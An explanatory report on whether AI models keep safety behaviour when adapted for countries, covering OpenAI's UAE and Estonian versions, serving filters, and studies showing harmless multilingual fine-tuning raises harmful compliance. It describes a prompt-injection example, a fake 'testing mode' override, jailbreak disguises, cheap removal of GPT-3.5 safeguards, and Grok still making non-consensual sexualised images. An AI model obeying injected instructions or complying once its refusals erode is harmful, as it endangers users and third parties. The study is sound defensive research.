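# Whether AI models stay safe when adapted to different countries' rules, and what car certification shows

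## What regional versions of AI models are, and what must survive in them

A regional variant of an AI model is a version adapted to the law, language or policy of one jurisdiction. The companies that make the most capable models, known as frontier models, have mostly sold the same model everywhere and tested it for safety before release, but OpenAI has begun to make versions for single countries. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It was to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might carry content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would project the monarchy's political line. OpenAI would still offer the global ChatGPT in the country.

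Suppose OpenAI tests its global model and finds that it refuses to help make a nerve agent, gives sound advice about an overdose, and, when working on a user's computer, leaves alone files it has no reason to touch. Engineers then change the model for the United Arab Emirates. Both versions are called ChatGPT, but the test results for the first may not hold for the second. Whether each result still holds depends on what the engineers changed and how much that behaviour relied on it.

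Car makers have faced a similar question for decades, because they sell one model family under many legal systems and regulators must decide which tests to repeat when a design changes. One tool regulators use is type approval, in which an authority approves a design before sale and the approval covers every unit built to that design. Type approval has had both successes and failures.

### How a model gets its behaviour

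The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into several stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, then clean and filter them. In pretraining, a neural network learns from this material to predict what comes next in a text. This produces a set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. For safety, developers can filter out examples that contain dangerous knowledge. The mix of languages in the data also affects how well the model later handles each of them. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that English made up roughly 92 to 95 per cent of the training data for two American models, GPT-3 and Llama 3.

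After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. It learns to do so in post-training, when the developer changes its weights again by training it on much smaller sets of examples, such as sample conversations and ratings of answers. Further training on a smaller set like this is called fine-tuning. The model learns to refuse some requests largely at this stage, in much the same way as it learns to be polite or to format a table. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, and the weights contain no list of banned requests that an engineer could copy intact from one version to the next.

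Training can also teach a model behaviour its developers did not intend, and it can never cover every situation, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The document adds that a model may give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then act differently in unfamiliar circumstances. A model is likely to encounter many such circumstances in a new country with its own slang, institutions and disputes.

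After training, the developer can still steer the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks such instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in conversation. They are followed by OpenAI's own system-level instructions, instructions from outside developers who build products on the model, users' instructions, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can change. In one example, a system message announces a special testing mode in which the model should ignore all safety policies, and a user then asks for sexual content involving a minor. The model should still refuse, because a root rule outranks the system message. The document describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI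 acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match it.

The software around the model can include a serving filter, which blocks or edits requests or answers without changing the weights. The filter is often a smaller AI model. One example is *Breeze Guard*, a safety model for Taiwanese Mandarin with eight billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) argues that general-purpose safety models can overlook harmful content that a local speaker would recognise at once. On the developers' own Taiwanese test, Breeze Guard did substantially better than a leading general-purpose safety model of the same size, especially on scams and financial malpractice. Developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report*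 (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

A test result applies to a particular combination of weights, system prompt and filter. If a developer changes only the filter, results for the model without the filter still hold, but results for the whole product need to be rechecked. A new system prompt leaves the weights unchanged but gives the model different instructions, so earlier results are good evidence about the variant but not a guarantee. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so nobody can assume that earlier behavioural results still hold without testing the new version. The Emirati version falls in this last group if OpenAI builds it as Albergotti describes.

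### What counts as a regional variant

The original model is the one a developer releases generally. A regional variant is a version of it whose weights, system prompt or filter someone has changed for one jurisdiction. News reports and government announcements often confuse regional variants with several related things that fall outside this definition.

Translation is similar to regional adaptation, but it does not by itself produce a variant. The original model is still the original when it answers in Greek, and adding a Greek menu does not change how it decides what to answer. Whether it is as safe in Greek as in English is a question about the original model. Training the model further on Greek examples does produce a variant, even if the only aim is fluency. Governments also seem to see the difference. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which sets out OpenAI's localization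 policy, reports that they ask for "sovereign AI they can build with us" and want more than a translated system.

Separately, a contract may require that conversations stay on servers in the country. This can matter a great deal for privacy and for who can demand access, but the model weights on those servers may be identical to those used elsewhere.

A national partnership does not imply a national model. When OpenAI announced an agreement with Chile in November 2026, the stated aims were AI adoption in public administration, training for civil servants and help for start-ups, all of which the original model can serve. Earlier that month, Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI on government services and education, among other things, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Work of that sort could run on either the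 original model or a regional variant.

Regional variants are hardest to distinguish from models that a country trains for itself. Abu Dhabi also has home-grown models, such as Jais 3, an Arabic system from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the local firm Inception that Arafa (2026) describes in *Talking your language*. People often call such models "sovereign", but Chae and colleagues searched the academic literature and found no accepted definition of the term. Their working definition requires that the developer be mainly domestic, that the training data be chosen to reflect the country's language and culture, and that the model be presented as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred ones. HyperClovaX, which the South Korean company Naver trained mainly on Korean text, meets this definition. So does Typhoon, from the Thai company SCBX, although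 SCBX made it by fine-tuning the American Llama 3. The two models differ in whether earlier test results could still apply. Typhoon is a regional variant made by a company other than the original developer, so one can ask how much of Llama 3's safety behaviour it kept. HyperClovaX has no original to inherit results from, so its developer has to establish everything from scratch.

Neither route guarantees a model that knows the country well. Chae and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions from sources such as school and citizenship exams. OpenAI's GPT-4o beat HyperClovaX by about 16 percentage points on Korean questions and Typhoon by about 27 on Thai ones. They also found that developers of sovereign models had often neglected basic safety, and that Typhoon came without documented safety measures. All these models are old now, but the comparison still helps explain why a government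 might prefer an adapted frontier model to a weaker one of its own, especially as very few countries can build a frontier model.

Regional variants arise because speech laws forbid some content, product rules such as those of the EU and China put duties on suppliers, people want a model that handles their language and dialect well, and governments want AI they can call their own. These reasons lead to quite different changes. For example, OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows local curricula, which is very different from making a chatbot follow a political line.

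### Five core safety properties

Versions of a model for different countries can properly differ in accent, manners, school syllabus and, up to a point, what the law lets them discuss. The core safety properties are the behaviours that should hold in every version. No statute sets out an agreed list of them. The five below draw heavily on OpenAI's published commitments, and another selection would be defensible. It might include privacy, which is among OpenAI's red lines, the principles it promises to uphold in every deployment. But privacy depends as much on how a service stores and shares data as on how the model behaves.

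The first property is refusing help with severe harm. OpenAI's Model Spec lists weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse, persecution and mass surveillance as examples. The last two matter here because a state is the party most likely to want help with them, and a state may also be the customer for the variant. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI has since revised the document, in October 2026, to organise it around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged. Researchers measure this property with the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out.

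Resisting attempts to trick the model is a separate property, because a model that refuses a plain request may grant the same request when it is disguised by a role-play, an invented emergency or a claim of special authority. A successful disguise is usually called a jailbreak. Some tricks are aimed at the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary, but the article contains an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should point out the instruction and not follow it. A regional variant may encounter such tricks in dialects and idioms that the original model's testers never tried.

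The third behavior that must survive is giving safety-critical information, such as what to do about a poisoning, a suicidal friend or an approaching flood. The danger is that a regional version will withhold it. Albergotti imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights might be told that the request breaks the law. A crude filter enforcing that ban could also block a question about preventing HIV. OpenAI promises easy access to safety-critical information in its own consumer products. It encourages outside developers who build on its models to do the same but does not require it, so the promise might not cover a service that a ministry built itself.

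The fourth property is that the model does not deceive users about facts or about what it has left out. If a variant tells users that local law prevents an answer, they know something is missing and can look elsewhere, but they have no reason to look if it presents a partial account as complete. On this view, a model can follow a legal restriction and remain honest if it tells users when something has been left out, which OpenAI promises for ChatGPT in its localization policy. If the model were required to assert an official falsehood, disclosing omissions would not make it honest.

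The last property, staying within authorised tasks, concerns agents, which are models that take actions such as sending emails, editing files or making purchases. OpenAI describes an agreed scope that fixes which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. The same 2025 text bars the model from setting itself up as an enforcer of law or morality. A regional variant that declines a question forbidden by local law is therefore still doing its job, but it would exceed its authorised tasks if it reported the user to the police on its own initiative. The standard for the original model can also change. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's October 2026 revision moved the control of side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user's explicit instruction can override it. Anyone who compares a variant with "the original" should therefore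 say which release of the original they mean.

### Too much compliance and too much refusal

A variant can become less safe in two ways. It may carry out harmful requests that the original refused, or it may refuse harmless and even urgent ones. Both are forms of safety drift, which is any change in safety behaviour that comes from adapting a model for another purpose. The two errors need separate measures, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on a test of harmful requests but would not help someone asking about a poisoning.

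Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, found that training unrelated to safety made models comply with harmful requests more often in some cases and less often in others. They fine-tuned six small open models on 1,000 harmless question-and-answer pairs, in English and in eight other languages, then tested them with 440 harmful requests in English and in the language of the fine-tuning. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, one of Google's Gemma models complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. The versions of that model fine-tuned in other languages generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English than before, so a developer who tested only in English could have concluded that the adaptation was harmless or even beneficial.

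In the smallest model in the study, from Alibaba's Qwen family, the harmful compliance rate instead fell after fine-tuning in every language except Chinese. The model also complied less often with ordinary requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had damaged it. A harmful compliance rate can therefore fall because a model has become worse at answering anything. The models in the study have at most four billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so the effects may differ in size in a national version of ChatGPT.

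## Where developers make the regional changes

A developer can adapt a model to a country at several depths. The shallowest option is to withhold the model, or one of its features, from people there. Deeper options are writing a regional system prompt, adding a serving filter, fine-tuning the weights, and returning to pretraining with more local text. Shallow changes are usually easier to undo. If somebody obtains a copy of the weights, it will include any changes made to the weights but not the shallower changes, which stay on the developer's servers.

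| Change | What it alters | Core safety properties most exposed | How to undo it | Does it travel with copied weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model or feature | Who can use it | Safety-critical information, if people lose the service | Restore access | No |
| Regional system prompt | Standing instructions | Honesty, safety-critical information, staying within authorised tasks | Edit the text | No |
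| Serving filter | Which requests and answers get through | Safety-critical information, and honesty if it blocks silently | Switch it off | No |
| LoRA adapter | A small set of added weights | All five | Detach it | Only if copied too, or merged into the main weights |
| Full fine-tuning | The model's own weights | All five | Go back to a saved copy of the original | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | The model's own weights, usually more extensively | All five | Go back to a saved copy and lose the local knowledge | Yes |

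Someone who steals a national model's weights leaves behind its censorship filter, but also any filter that blocked questions about weapons. A protection must be in the weights to survive copying, and fine-tuning can damage it there.

### Withholding a model or a feature

Withholding a model does not change the answers it gives to people who still have access, so its original test results still apply. But withholding it can make people without access less safe if they turn to a worse model.

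It can also leave one country on a different release. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* describes an option for business and education customers in which OpenAI runs the model only on chips inside the UAE. The option supported only GPT-5.2 and lacked image generation and several other features. OpenAI had not adapted anything to Emirati law or culture. But once it updates its models elsewhere, a customer who needs local processing may be using an older release, with any safety faults that the newer one has fixed.

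xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, withheld a feature by location in January 2026. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or less. On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer make such edits for anyone. It also said it would block users from generating images of real people in underwear and similar clothing in countries where such images are illegal. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested the new limits with photographs of themselves and their colleagues. In February they reported that Grok's public account on X had become much more restrained, but that the chatbot still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts, even when they had told it that the person did not consent.

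This kind of block has to cover every way of reaching the model, and the operator has to know where the user is, which a virtual private network can disguise. The user's location is also a poor guide to the harm, because the person in the photograph may live in a country that bans sexual images made without consent, even if the user's country does not. If refusing to make these images is a core safety property, the refusal should not depend on where the user is.

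### System prompts and the Estonian student app

A regional system prompt is quick to write and change. Developers can use it to set the language and manner of the answers, but also to instruct the model to avoid a subject and hide that it is doing so. A prompt could widen an agent's task, for example by instructing it to report certain users. OpenAI intends its root rules to outrank any such instruction, but its models do not follow the ranking perfectly.

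OpenAI's pilot for students in Estonia seems to adapt ChatGPT mainly through prompts. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes an educational ChatGPT with "prompts customized to Estonia teaching and culture". The app is part of a national programme called AI Leap, and researchers at the University of Tartu helped to build it. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, ordinary ChatGPT will write an essay on the Greek gods when asked, while the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. The app also keeps its answers brief and replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

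Some local changes are made for safety. In *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Ivo Visak, who heads the foundation, says that students tend to use AI tools like diaries and mix schoolwork with personal matters. A student in distress needs the European emergency number, 112, and the names of Estonian youth services, not generic advice to call 911. AI Leap therefore insisted that the app be able to recognise warning signs in a chat and direct the student to Estonian support. Estonian law treats these chats as private correspondence, which teachers cannot read without the student's explicit consent. In some cases the app's reply may be the only help a student gets, so a version that gave the same answers as the original could be less safe.

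The pilot has grown quickly. About 900 students tried the app in late 2025, and Apolitical reports that it became available nationally in late January 2026, after parliament had created a legal basis for using AI in formal teaching. By March, 7,700 of the roughly 20,000 students in the two year groups covered had activated accounts, and just under half of those with accounts used the app each week. In September the programme was expanding to vocational schools, according to *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), a report in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomised trial of the app's effect on learning, with results due later in 2026.

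AI Leap continually tests the app against 19 criteria for good tutoring, which Estonian educational psychologists wrote. They include whether the app helps a student to plan and whether it prompts them to find their own mistakes. The foundation also commissioned an independent risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which worked on it during the first half of 2026. According to AI Leap's summary, the Centre's experts studied documents, interviewed people involved and identified 12 risks. One is "value drift", the possibility that an app controlled by a foreign company will convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state.

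This is more public scrutiny than most school software gets, but it does not show whether the app kept ChatGPT's safety behaviour. Neither OpenAI nor AI Leap appears to have published a safety test comparing how ordinary ChatGPT and the Estonian app respond to the same harmful requests and pleas for help. Such a test would be fairly easy to run if the two versions differ mainly in their prompts.

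### Serving filters and Apple's plan for China

Developers can use a serving filter to enforce a speech law without retraining the model. When the filter fails, it typically blocks too much. A filter that edits answers can also remove a paragraph and leave text that looks complete. Engineers must also decide whether to add the regional filter to the global one or replace the global one with it. Replacing it may remove protections unrelated to local law, such as those against requests involving weapons or child abuse.

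Apple's plans for China show how a filter can divide responsibility between companies. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple would use his company's AI in iPhones sold in China. Bloomberg reported that month that Apple intended to keep its own models on the phones and add a layer of Alibaba software that could censor the models' output to meet the government's requirements. Apple needed Chinese regulators to approve the features and was still waiting in mid-2025.

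Under that plan, Apple could truthfully say that its model was the same in Shanghai as in Chicago, but Alibaba could still change what a Chinese user sees. Someone would have to test the two companies' systems together, and test them again whenever either company made an update.

### Changes to the weights, and the Emirati version

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that a prompt controls poorly, such as fluency in a dialect or a consistent political tone. Training a LoRA adapter, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights frozen. Those weights are arranged in grids of numbers called matrices. For a matrix *W*, engineers train two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*, and the model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, which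 is a common setting, the adapter adds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many.

A developer could therefore keep one original model and attach a different adapter for each country. The changes are then easy to reverse, but even a small adapter can have large effects, because *BA* alters the result of every calculation that uses *W*. Full fine-tuning changes *W* itself, so the developer needs a saved copy of the original to undo the change. With either method, training on harmless local examples can change how often a model refuses harmful requests.

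Semafor's Reed Albergotti reported that OpenAI was fine-tuning an Emirati ChatGPT for government use. That would be an example of a developer making regional changes to the model itself, but it is unclear what has become of the project. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) cites a senior Abu Dhabi official as saying that the emirate's partnership with OpenAI began early in 2026. On 2 November, Abu Dhabi bodies signed four agreements with the company. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, which carries the state news agency's account, refers to OpenAI's GPT models and "frontier models" running on chips in the UAE, but does not mention a specially tuned version or a safety test of one.

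One of the November projects shows how much localization is possible without changing a model's weights. Abu Dhabi is converting a set of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that a model can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that the first pilot, which covers food imports, is already in use. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. The local knowledge is in the documents the model consults, so an ordinary GPT model could check the applications. If a rule changes, staff can update the document without retraining the model.

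The two accounts of the Emirati work are compatible, because the government could use an original model for permits and a tuned one for talking to the public. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI finished the tuned version, dropped it or made it part of something else. OpenAI does not appear to have published a safety test comparing the model before and after tuning. Such a test matters more here than in Estonia, because changing a model's weights can affect behaviour that nobody meant to change.

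Continued pretraining changes the model most deeply. Engineers resume the stage in which the model learns to predict text, using a large body of local material such as books, newspapers, laws and web pages. This suits a language that the original model barely knows, since a few thousand sample conversations cannot teach much vocabulary or history. But it can weaken what the model learned in post-training, including its refusals, so developers normally have to repeat post-training. The refusals in the finished variant then come largely from that new round, so test results for the original are weak evidence about them. The model can also absorb a government's line without anyone instructing it to, if most of the country's newspapers follow that line.

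### What OpenAI promises about localization

OpenAI's localization policy, published on 6 February 2026, limits what a regional version may do, whichever of these methods produced it. Some of the limits are red lines for every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries, its programme for working with governments. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to be used to help cause severe harm, for manipulation, for "targeted or scaled exclusion", or to erode participation in civic processes.

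The policy sets further rules for products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. Localization may affect an answer's language or tone, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, each affected answer must state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI also promises to identify anything it adds.

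These rules are unusually specific, and outsiders could check them by asking the same question in two countries and comparing the answers. The rules also partly conflict. Suppose a user asks how a government handled a protest, and local law forbids mentioning the deaths. ChatGPT could give the rest of the story and add a notice that it has omitted information about casualties for legal reasons. The reader would know roughly what was missing, but the balance of facts would still have changed. OpenAI allowed for such cases in its October 2025 Model Spec, which says that localization should never override its binding principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February policy leaves those words out of the matching promise, but OpenAI clearly still expects legal omissions, since the policy explains how to label them. The policy has no rule for a country that also bans the label.

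### Which versions the promises cover

The rules on factual balance and on marking omissions apply to what OpenAI calls first-party, direct-to-consumer products. As with safety-critical information, OpenAI only encourages outside developers and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow them, because doing so "may not make sense in all cases". Both groups must still follow its usage policies.

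A government's version could fall on either side of this line. If OpenAI offered an Emirati ChatGPT to the public, the consumer promises should apply in full. A ministry that bought ChatGPT for its staff would be an organisation, and one that built a citizens' help service on OpenAI's models would be a developer. The wording suggests that either could leave out facts without telling users. The red lines would still apply in both cases. A service that pushed a ruling family's views might breach the ban on manipulation, but the policy does not define where persuasion becomes manipulation.

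Even the Estonian app, OpenAI's example in the policy, seems to fall outside the consumer promises. It runs on ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI supplies to institutions. Estonian students have some assurance of getting safety-critical information because AI Leap made it a condition, but a government less interested in the matter might not ask for it.

OpenAI responds that people can always get "a transparent experience" from its consumer products. This is a safeguard where the global ChatGPT stays available, as Albergotti reported it would in the UAE, but it only helps people who suspect that something is missing and are free to look elsewhere. A civil servant may have to use the ministry's system, and a government can block the global ChatGPT.

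Critics had raised the underlying problem before the policy appeared. In The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, accepts that AI adapted to people's own languages could be valuable, but asks "how to protect human rights against government demands" when the partner is a state. According to the article, OpenAI had not explained who would define a country's local values. Computer Weekly cites the campaign groups Freedom House and Human Rights Watch on the UAE's record of jailing critics and tolerating no independent media.

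The February policy partly addresses this by ruling out some government requests, but it does not settle who decides what counts as a local value. In Estonia, the education ministry, university researchers and OpenAI shaped the app together, and outside experts then published their worries about it. Reports on the Emirati agreements describe no comparable review. OpenAI also does not name an outside body in the policy that would check whether a regional version follows the rules.

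### What Anthropic and Google allow to vary

Anthropic's rules for its model, Claude, depend more on who deploys it than on where. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists hard constraints that no instruction can lift, such as the ban on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Operators, Anthropic's term for businesses and others who build on Claude, may restrict its topics or change its manner. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. These protections reach further than OpenAI's consumer promises because they also apply when another organisation runs the service. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company says that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it, which could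 include a version trained for one government.

Anthropic also varies access by region. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries where it does not offer Claude, including China, even if those companies operate elsewhere.

Google has limited some of its Gemini chatbot's answers by country. In March 2024 it announced restrictions on election questions in countries that were holding elections, including India and the United States. Gemini declined such questions and suggested that users try Google Search. Users lost some useful answers, but they could see that Gemini was declining and knew where else to look. Google's policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI products, as revised in December 2024, lists the same banned uses for every country.

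## What regional fine-tuning does to refusals, and how the damage is repaired

A developer that fine-tunes a model for Brazil or India usually wants to improve its Portuguese or Hindi, but fine-tuning can also weaken the model's refusals without the developer intending it. According to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents, and found that harmless data also weakened the safeguards to some extent. The most thorough evidence so far on the effect of harmless data in other languages comes from an experiment by Hawkins and colleagues.

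### The same lessons in nine languages

Hawkins and colleagues needed training sets that differed in little but language. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate the 1,000 English questions and answers, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and had Gemini translate the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then trained LoRA adapters on each version for the six models, two each from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. Because training results vary by chance, they trained each combination of model and language three times with one pass through the data and three times with three passes. Including the six original models and 27 runs at other settings, they evaluated 357 models.

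The 440 harmful requests cover 44 topics. Native speakers corrected their translations. Software translated the answers back into English, and another model judged whether each one complied. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the smallest model in each family complied with after one pass through the data.

| Model | Fine-tuned in | English test, before → after | Test in tuning language, before → after |
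|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
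| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

After Portuguese tuning, Gemma-3-1B complied with roughly 317 of the 440 requests in English, up from about 133, even though nothing in the 1,000 examples encouraged this. Testing in one language is not enough, whichever language it is. Hindi tuning made Llama-3.2-1B more compliant in English and less compliant in Hindi, so a developer who tested only in Hindi would have reported an improvement.

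The opposite mistake was possible with the larger Gemma-3-4B. Its compliance barely changed in English after English tuning, but it complied four times as often in Portuguese after Portuguese tuning. In about two-thirds of cases across all the models, tuning and testing in another language raised compliance by a larger factor than tuning and testing in English.

Qwen3-0.6B instead complied less often after fine-tuning, which seems to have damaged it. It also had few refusals to lose, since it complied with 83 per cent of the English requests before fine-tuning. Longer training can damage other models too. When Hawkins and colleagues trained for five passes through the data in a smaller set of runs, harmful compliance often dropped to zero, which they took as a sign that the models had collapsed.

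Reviewers judged 17 per cent of the sampled Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2 per cent in any other language, so the Irish results may reflect bad translation more than the language itself. For the other languages, translation quality did not correspond to the size of the safety change.

A later experiment found that refusals can weaken even in a language absent from the training data. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic safety classifier flagged 5.2 per cent of the model's answers to harmful requests in Korean before fine-tuning and 17.9 per cent afterwards, while English showed no detectable change. When they removed all the Korean examples and trained again, the Korean figure was still about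 18 per cent. Training on English alone raised the Korean figure by 8 points.

The classifier overestimated the damage. In a run where it measured a 14-point rise, three native Korean speakers, who did not know which model had produced which answer, each found a rise of 6 to 10 points. Even the smaller rise matters, because it means that a developer who adapts a model for one country can weaken its refusals for speakers of another country's language, where the developer would not normally think to check.

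### How a model can recognise harm and still comply

As a model processes a request, each layer turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called an internal state. Harmful and harmless requests tend to produce different states. Hawkins and colleagues measured this difference.

1. They gave the original model 44 harmful requests, one per topic, and 44 harmless ones, and recorded its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each.
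2. They averaged the states for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result, *v*, is the model's safety direction.
3. They did the same for the fine-tuned model and calculated the shift, Δ*v* = *v*(tuned) − *v*(original).
4. They reduced the shifts to two dimensions, measured how long each one was, and compared its length with the change in harmful compliance in English.

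Real states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. If the harmful average is (5, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1), then *v* is (4, 0). Suppose fine-tuning moves the harmful average to (3, 2) and doesn't change the harmless average. The new direction is (2, 1), so the shift is (−2, 1), which has a length of about 2.2.

In both Llama models, the shortest shifts went with the largest rises in compliance, and longer ones with a return to refusing. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, short shifts went with extra refusals, and longer ones with a return to the original rate. English tuning produced the longest shift in five of the six models but often changed compliance least. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small shift disturbs the safety direction without fully rebuilding it, and that in this state Llama models default to complying while the mid-sized Gemma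 and Qwen models default to refusing.

This account describes the pattern but doesn't explain why the defaults differ. It rests on nine fine-tuning languages per model and fits only four of the six models. Gemma-3-1B, where the damage was greatest, showed no consistent relationship between the length of the shift and compliance.

A study of larger models helps to locate the problem. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Chat software wraps each request in fixed markers that show where the user's text ends and the answer begins. The researchers looked at the models' internal states at the last token of the request and at the last marker before the answer. At each point, they trained a simple classifier,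 known as a probe, on the original model's internal states to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. At the last marker, harmful requests had moved closer to harmless ones. The typical version kept 38 per cent of the original separation between the two groups where refusals had weakened, and 87 per cent where they had held.

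Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refused a request for instructions on robbing a bank. After fine-tuning on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction set, it began to plan the robbery, but after the same amount of training on school maths problems it still refused. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one, the request's score at the last marker fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after the Alpaca training, but only to 1.01 after the maths training.

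So the fine-tuned model still carries the information that the request is harmful, but it seems less able to turn that information into a refusal. *DataShield* (2026) similarly concludes from experiments on three other models that harmless fine-tuning leaves the perception of harm intact but makes models more compliant in general. Cao and colleagues caution that a probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, and that the drift at the last marker may accompany the weaker refusals without causing them. The contrast was also less sharp on requests from sources that the probe had not seen, where the separation at the end of the request fell to 84 per cent of the original.

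Their results may also explain why the distance that internal states moved was such a poor guide to refusals in the multilingual experiment. The states moved a good deal even in versions that kept refusing. Refusal depended on whether the states for harmful requests moved towards those for harmless ones just before the answer. The size of the change to the weights is not decisive either. When Nikkumbh and colleagues altered Tiny Aya's weights at random, by as much as fine-tuning had, the Korean figure did not rise detectably.

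### Why refusals are easy to overwrite

If the model still detects the harm, something must make the refusal itself fragile. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) attributes this fragility to the stock phrases that models learn to refuse with. Half of Llama-3-8B's answers to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while its answers to harmless instructions had no such common opening.

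To see what a model learns from a stock phrase, researchers trained some copies of a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal and others to answer with a fixed, unrelated sentence. The models learned both in about 100 training steps and applied them equally well to new harmful requests. A fixed refusal is therefore learned much like any arbitrary sentence. It has little connection with the content of the request or the model's usual writing, and later training can replace it without changing much else.

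They also tried refusals that explain what is wrong with the particular request. These lasted longer, as described below, which supports the account. But they were also wordier and more varied, and the experiments do not fully separate the effects of length and variety from the effect of the reasoning.

Researchers disagree about which harmless training data weaken refusals most. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, it was general instructions. Alpaca, a dataset of such instructions, weakened refusals in all 21 of the main runs that used it, typically raising harmful compliance by 22 points, while maths problems weakened them in only one of the seven main models. Yet *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which examples in mathematical formats, or with lists and bullet points, were among the most harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also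 reports that the same kind of maths problems made Llama-2 and Mistral models less safe. Regional training sets usually resemble Alpaca more than maths problems, with a wide mix of questions and helpful answers, so they are probably among the riskier kinds of data.

### Why capability scores miss the drift

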